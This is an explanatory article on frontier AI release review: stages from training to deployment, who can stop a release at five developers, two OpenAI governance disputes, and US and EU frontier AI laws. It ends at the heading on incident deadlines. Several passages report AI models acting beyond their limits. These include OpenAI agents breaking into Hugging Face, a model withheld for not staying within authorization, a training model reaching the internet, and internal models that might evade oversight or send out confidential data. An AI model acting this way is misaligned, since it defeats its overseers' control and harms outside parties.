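# Legal and safety review before frontier AI releases, and how far it can guard against unforeseen risks

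## What release review covers and how it came about

Release review is the set of legal, safety and policy checks that a company carries out on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a new model feature, before people outside the company can use it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reviewer who finds a problem can advise against release or ask for a delay, but more often asks for a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a misuse filter or an access limit. No review removes every danger, so someone in the company has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

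The term "release review" has become slightly misleading. In 2026 OpenAI moved many of its checks earlier, to training runs and to its own staff's use of unreleased models, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. How far such checks can guard against unforeseen harms depends a good deal on who is checking, what they look for, and when.

### What each group looks for

Lawyers assess legal exposure, which is the chance that someone will sue or fine the company over what the model does, and compliance, which is whether the company has done what statutes, contracts and its own published promises require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, puts the company's legal function in charge of the process for updating the document and describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the people who manage risk follow it. One model can raise legal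 questions under both California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland for compliance with the EU code.

Safety staff look for dangerous capability and dangerous behaviour, and a model can have one without the other. Capability is what the model could help someone do, or could do on its own. Behaviour is what it tends to do when people put it to work. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded to this capability with stronger safeguards. Later that month, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI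 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

Policy staff look at effects on the public and on governments. Their work usually covers writing the rules on what users may do and dealing with officials. A policy reviewer might ask whether the model lends itself to election interference, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, or whether a government should hear about a new capability before the press does. Of the three groups, policy staff can have the weakest formal standing. For example, OpenAI's list of posts that may propose changes to its governance framework includes the General Counsel, the Chief Compliance Officer and the Head of Preparedness (who runs the work on severe risks), but no head of policy.

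### One model from training to later updates

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under this definition, a model can be deployed before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

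Before the training run starts, there is no model to test, so safety staff can test earlier models and estimate how dangerous abilities grow with size, as the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended. Lawyers ask what the training data contains, whether the company may use it, and whether the run will use enough computing power to bring the model under a frontier AI statute. Staff can also remove training data likely to give the model dangerous abilities. Policy staff ask which governments expect to hear about the run.

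During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and safety staff test some of them on a schedule fixed in advance. A bad result can lead the company to pause or adjust the run. Capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards, may already apply at this point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

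After a successful training run, the raw model goes through post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, partly by reinforcement learning (the developer rewards good results and the model adjusts). Much of the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage, so behavioural tests start to become informative. Red teamers, who attack a model the way an adversary would, can begin work before the model is finished. Over several months before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Meanwhile, policy staff decide which requests the model should refuse, and lawyers review its answers on matters such as private individuals or medical treatment.

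Next comes internal deployment, when the developer's own employees start using the model for their work. Employees can connect a model to things no customer could reach, so this stage carries its own risks, even though it seems to fit the UK government's advice to try small-scale and reversible uses before large or irreversible ones. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI staff can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Safety staff therefore watch for a model that gets round security limits or sends confidential material outside. For lawyers, an important question is whether the developer's governance framework covers internal use. OpenAI applies the risk process in its framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk comes from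 a model circumventing oversight.

Then a few outsiders get access: government testers, independent evaluators and perhaps selected customers. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to assess the model's cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Policy staff handle the official side, and lawyers draft the confidentiality terms. Safety staff compare the outsiders' results with their own, but this is of little use if the outsiders had only a few days with a model that had all its safeguards on. The UK government therefore advised developers to give evaluators enough time and versions of the model without the safety mitigations. It also wanted developers to inform governments when a model reaches a risk threshold and again before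 deployment.

All these questions must be answered by general release. Safety staff complete the system card, the public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Lawyers check that the published documents comply with the statutes and that the tests support the claims in the launch material. Policy staff brief officials and prepare for public reaction. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level. When it deploys a model, it records why the risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards.

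A model that stays on the developer's own servers keeps changing after launch. It may gain a web browser or the ability to run code, and either can make it more dangerous without further training, so the UK paper suggested a new risk assessment when such tools are added. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. If a change to the model goes wrong, the developer can still roll it back by restoring the earlier version.

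### From GPT-2 to checks before training

The first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model was GPT-2. OpenAI announced this text generator in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This approach, called staged release, opens a system to more users or adds to its powers in steps, with a check at each step. Later, as Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products, the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The board's handling of GPT-4 was afterwards disputed.

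When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the United States had no binding rules on how to test such a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* therefore compared OpenAI's testing with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued that January.

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in the autumn of 2023. These are policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the idea that year, and Anthropic published the first framework in September. In October the UK government, preparing to host an AI Safety Summit, collected nine "emerging processes" from companies and researchers, ranging from model evaluations to audits of training data. It called the collection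 a menu and mandated none of it. Parts of the paper were well ahead of practice, such as its call for risk assessment before training and its treatment of a company's internal use of a model as a stage with its own risks. OpenAI told the summit that it was setting up a Preparedness team, and in December it published the first version of its own framework. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that an advisory group would review safety reports and executives would make decisions, which the board could reverse.

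At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set out conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

The laws of 2025 and 2026 made part of this mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's code of practice addresses many of the same subjects. One effect was a second set of documents. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and its governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements.

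The latest change is a push to review safety during training as well as before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards for training and deployment together, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models in-house becomes riskier as they become more capable. By late September it was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured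 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

Outside organisations are also starting to review models earlier. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, two of which, METR and Goodfire, will study training itself, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same week, has a separate section on internal deployment. Most public information about these new checks comes from OpenAI, and the outside organisations have yet to publish their reports.

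### Anticipation and four classes of risk

All of this is anticipatory risk management, which means identifying possible harms and acting against them before they happen. Its counterpart is resilience, the ability to notice, limit and recover from harm that happens anyway. Anticipation works only on risks that somebody has thought of, and a company may think of a risk and still not let it affect a release. It therefore helps to sort risks by what people knew beforehand. A family that rents out a holiday cottage can serve as an example.

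The developer has already listed and tested for some risks, such as help with cyberattacks, for which it has written tiers and set evaluations. Testing can still miss a listed risk. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define tests that would detect all the identified risks reliably enough, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Other risks are known to someone in the company, but release does not depend on addressing them. Sometimes this is the company's choice. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, among its systemic risks, but holds that monitoring after release deals with many forms of it better than testing beforehand, which puts manipulation at least close to this class. In other cases, the person who decides on the release never learns of the risk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group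 Nightingale, had this problem in mind when she criticised the terms OpenAI gave its outside assessors, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors could read the company's Slack, and only two seemed free to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

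A third class consists of risks that a careful developer could have found but did not. A household equivalent is a bird's nest in a boiler flue that the yearly inspection would have revealed, had the family booked one. In law, such a risk is called foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer should have expected that kind of harm, whether or not this developer did. IT之家 reported that an OpenAI model in training reached the internet in September 2026 through a faulty network setting. That fault arguably belongs in this class, since a check of the settings might have caught it.

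The last category is risks that nobody has yet conceived of. For example, the coolant in a refrigerator bought in 1955 would later help to thin the ozone layer, but no chemist proposed the mechanism until 1974, so even the most thorough inspection in 1955 would have passed the refrigerator. Nobody can give a current AI example, because a risk that someone can name no longer belongs in this category. OpenAI acknowledged more generally in *Our approach to AI safety* that, despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

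People will argue most over the border between the third and fourth classes. After an accident the harm looks obvious, and the injured party will say that any careful developer would have foreseen it, while the developer will say that nobody could have. The dispute matters because review is built around foreseeable risks. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A risk nobody had conceived of falls outside that definition, however many people it might kill. A developer can prepare for such a risk only in general ways, by releasing in stages and staying able to detect problems and undo them.

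## Deciding who can stop a release

A company may release a model despite a known danger because the people who know about the danger cannot stop the release. A review body's power depends on whether it advises or decides, who appoints its members, who may overrule it and what record an overruling leaves. It also depends on who decides that a model needs review. Two well-documented disputes at OpenAI were about whether the reviewers would see the model at all, rather than whether they had a veto.

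### Choices in designing a review body

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns review to a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of leaders from across the company. Staff send the group a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which describes how a severe harm could come about, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or advise that the safeguards are inadequate and suggest stronger ones or narrower terms of release. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by prolonging the discussion.

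There is a reasonable case for keeping such a group advisory. One named person who decides cannot shift responsibility to a committee, and at OpenAI the leaders who decide also control the money for extra safeguards. A committee with a veto might refuse too much, since it would be blamed for an accident and get little credit for a good launch. The case against is that a chief executive under commercial pressure can ignore advice with almost no consequences. Overruling a body that has formally said no is harder, even for someone with the right to do so. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risks, which probably encourages the group to recommend conditions on a release rather than refusal.

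OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. They also let leadership remove a difficult member by waiting for the term to end, without having to dismiss anyone. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid being difficult. That reason would be weaker if the board made the appointments.

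If product teams decide whether their own models need review, they can bypass the review body. OpenAI's rule covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. When it is unclear whether the rule applies, the SAG decides.

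That is a useful power, but the group can only use it on cases that somebody brings to it. Small updates are the hardest cases, because an incremental update comes under the framework if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities, and the company may have to test the update to find that out. When OpenAI described its safety reviews between stages in November 2026, it said only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and did not say who chooses which ones.

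A board can act as a check on the chief executive if it hears about the decision in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. But the Preparedness Framework does not oblige leadership to notify the committee before each release, so a reversal may come after people have already used the model in ways that taking it off OpenAI's servers cannot undo.

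OpenAI's directors have complained about this kind of surprise before. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink, is the mother of four of his children, and was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

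OpenAI documents the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for releasing major deployments. However, the framework doesn't require leadership to record why it rejected the group's advice or to send those reasons to the board. An employee might learn that the group was overruled only by asking for the summary and noticing that the launch went against the recommendation. A better rule would require whoever overrules the group to sign a short explanation, which would go to the board before launch. This would take little effort, and it would protect an executive who had good reasons.

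### How five developers divide the decision

Developers revise these arrangements often, and it is not always clear which version applies. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. Yet when OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, its announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's separate governance framework of May 2026 had not replaced it.

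It also matters who can change the framework, because a company can get around a rule by rewriting it. At OpenAI, the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes and leadership decides, as it does with releases. At Anthropic, under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of carrying out the policy) proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority.

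The same two executives made the final decision on deployment. They had to share the reports behind it with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need the consent of either. By 26 May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, according to Anthropic's (2026) online version history. Version 3.0, in February, was a complete rewrite that introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

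Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust more say over outside scrutiny. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The right to approve reviewers is probably the most valuable of these changes, since a company that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. But none of them lets the Trust stop a release. If the Trust thought a launch was reckless, its strongest option would be to elect directors who might replace the chief executive, and that could be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

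Google DeepMind has, on paper, the most binding review of the five. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold can be generally released only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate. Google does not explain in the framework who appoints that body or who could overrule it. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, specialists assess the risks, and a senior leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", who are responsible for particular risks, but does not specify who decides on a release.

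| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, roles as in version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | No specific procedure; the board has its general authority, and the Trust can elect directors |
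| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not stated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Internal and outside specialists | Senior leadership team | Not stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last three rows describe frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have replaced since. Where an entry is "Not stated", someone may still have the power to stop a release, because any board can overrule the managers it employs. But Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. If either man insisted on a release, probably nobody inside the company could stop him.

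### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared should have been harder to ignore than an advisory group, because its members came from both companies. Microsoft says the partners set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. Microsoft also says the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

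The first public sign of trouble was a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Someone using the name Deepa Gupta wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had told a user in India "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those that testers of the new Bing search engine received the following February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. It also told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", which suggested that Indian users had been talking to older technology.

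A later *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, gave a different picture. It found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without clearance from the joint board, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw had told the *New York Times* that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests, but the company later confirmed that it was.

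OpenAI's part in this is harder to establish. According to Madhyamam, nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. If so, Altman may have had nothing to report at the meeting. But this account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from less senior staff who never passed it on. It is also unclear whether the chatbot in the forum complaint was running on GPT-4. The timing fits, but Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years by then.

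Microsoft's admission confirms that GPT-4 reached the Indian public through Bing. If the *New Yorker* is right about the missing clearance, the joint board failed because Microsoft could run the test without asking it. Microsoft has not explained why it went ahead, but it may have seen a small trial in one country as an experiment rather than a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines deployment to include release to certain users, which would have covered the trial, but this definition would have helped only if Microsoft had applied it. The board needed control over something Microsoft could not do without, such as the files or access keys for each new model. OpenAI could have withheld these until the board approved.

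### Murati's testimony about an exemption

The second dispute concerns what Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about the safety review of a new model. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024 for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. On 6 May 2026, the trial court in Oakland, California, played a recorded deposition in which Murati said under oath that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

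Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. TechYes quotes her as saying that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". Her words are consistent with an honest mistake. A lawyer might say, for example, that no law requires a review, and an executive might take this to mean that the company's own rules do not require one either. Murati evidently did not think it was an honest mistake, but the press reports give Kwon's view only through her.

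She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive when the board dismissed him in November 2023, and that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification. However, she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Musk's lawyers also used testimony from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Helen Toner, a former director, to challenge Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

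Altman's reported answers on the stand were about his honesty in general, not about the exemption. Asked whether he was an honest person, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when the lawyer challenged it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when lawyers asked about statements by Murati and other former employees, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony. He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive.

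OpenAI's defence mostly concerned Musk. Its lawyers argued that the company's mission had not changed, that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a non-profit, and that he sued only after founding a competitor (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality" (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict cleared the defendants of liability to Musk but did not settle whether Murati's account was true.

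If her account is right, the chief technology officer could learn of an exemption from review by word of mouth, from one executive's report of what the lawyers thought. She discovered the discrepancy because she was suspicious enough to check and senior enough to ask the general counsel. A junior product manager would probably have taken the chief executive's word. Companies could prevent this fairly easily by treating an exemption as valid only when the person entitled to grant it sends it in writing to the review body.

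Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG decides whether a doubtful case needs review, so a second-hand legal opinion should no longer be enough to exempt a model. But leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, so a chief executive could still skip the group without citing legal advice.

### Three lines of defence

Both disputes came to light more or less by luck, one through an informal conversation after a board meeting and the other through a private check. Large companies, and banks in particular, usually employ people to look for such gaps. They often divide the work using a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks day to day. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and safety, who set standards for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal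 audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports its findings to the board.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his later *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture than management does, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value is limited by the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

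Auditors would be well suited to checking whether models that needed review had received it. They could use server logs to list every model version that anyone outside the research team had used in the past year, then match each one to a review or a written exemption. This would probably have uncovered the Indian test, provided the auditors could see Microsoft's logs as well as OpenAI's. Auditors would do most of this work after the fact, so they would rarely stop a particular release, but a team that expected the check would have more reason to submit its next model.

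Some of this checking already happens without auditors. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its scaling policy and admitted several lapses. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all of the lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be true, but the company was assessing itself. In February 2026, it gave employees more ways to report suspected violations of the policy and a way to ask about them informally.

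The usual objection to the three lines is that they all report to the same chief executive, who can promote, move or dismiss the people in each. This is true of the first two. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a chief executive can normally reorganise such a team without asking the board. The standard answer is that internal audit, the third line, should report to the board's audit committee, which should appoint the head of audit, set the budget and be the only body that can dismiss the head. The chief executive should handle only everyday administration.

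That answer works only if the board can stand up to the chief executive. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which is the kind of problem an auditor is supposed to report. He returned within days, after staff and investors protested. Murati testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Directors who remember that may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive again, whatever the auditors find. Halting one release is a much smaller step, and the committee that can now take it could do so more easily if an auditor reported to it on the model before launch.

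## Finding the legal duties that apply before release

None of the main frontier AI laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois mainly require documents, some due by launch day and others after an accident. A board committee therefore cannot rely on a regulator to stop a dangerous launch. Its lawyers can tell it whether the launch would break the law because a document is missing, late or untrue.

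For each law, a legal team asks whether it covers the company and the model, what the company must have in place by the day of release, and which later events start a deadline. Each duty then needs a named person to carry it out. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time to establish what happened, and even less to decide who will notify the state.

### Companies and models covered

The three American laws share most of their definitions. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian statute, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so an update can push a model past the threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A developer is "large", and has most of the duties,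 if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a computing test for large developers but switched to California's revenue test in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

A start-up below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. However, the main civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a start-up that ignores these duties risks much less.

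Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. In practice, that includes every major developer. Only a few models now exceed the computing threshold, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

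The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most frontier developers show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary; Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

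The laws also differ in the harms they cover. In the state laws, "catastrophic risk" covers only a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The harm must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The EU code adds harmful manipulation, so a developer that tested only for the harms in the state laws would fall short of the code.

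| Law | In force | Due from a large developer by launch | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, safety framework, Model Report, summary of training data | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
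| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, transparency report, disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Disclosure statement, transparency report; safety framework from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

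A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million (3% of turnover) in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

### Documents due by launch day

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and incident response. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must list matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement. Because the report can appear at the same time as the model,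 the public may have no chance to object before release.

Lawyers need to know which event counts as deployment. In California, deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a team of outside testers therefore doesn't trigger the report, but a limited release to selected customers usually does. If Microsoft repeated its Indian test of GPT-4 with a model above the threshold, and ordinary users were simply using the product, the company would have trouble calling the test an evaluation.

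New York copies most of this and adds a filing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest any of the three states comes to licensing, but the statement covers only administrative details. The developer lists its names and addresses, three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It also pays a share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so the ban on operating without a statement probably matters more than the money.

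Illinois requires more, but its duties start later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement from January 2027, then a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as a first for a US state AI law. The penalties in the table are for failing to commission the audit, and they come from the engrossed version of the bill, which preceded the enrolled one.

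The date for the Illinois transparency report is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the state disclosure and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027, while Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions to start then. The Act gives no separate start date for the report, but part of the report depends on a framework that is not compulsory until 2028. A cautious developer would publish the report from January 2027. It has to write nearly the same report for California anyway, though Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

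In Europe, the first duty comes before or during training, when a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. By launch, the developer also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A developer that has signed the Code then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. It must also justify the decision to go ahead, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the developer allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification. OpenAI's rule about recording when its reasons "may no longer hold" closely follows this part of the Code.

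METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to meet the Code. It always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk it defines levels of capability, including at least one beyond what the company's models can do now, so that staff agree on safeguards before they need them. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR chose that threshold, and the Code lets developers set different ones.

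### Deadlines after an incident

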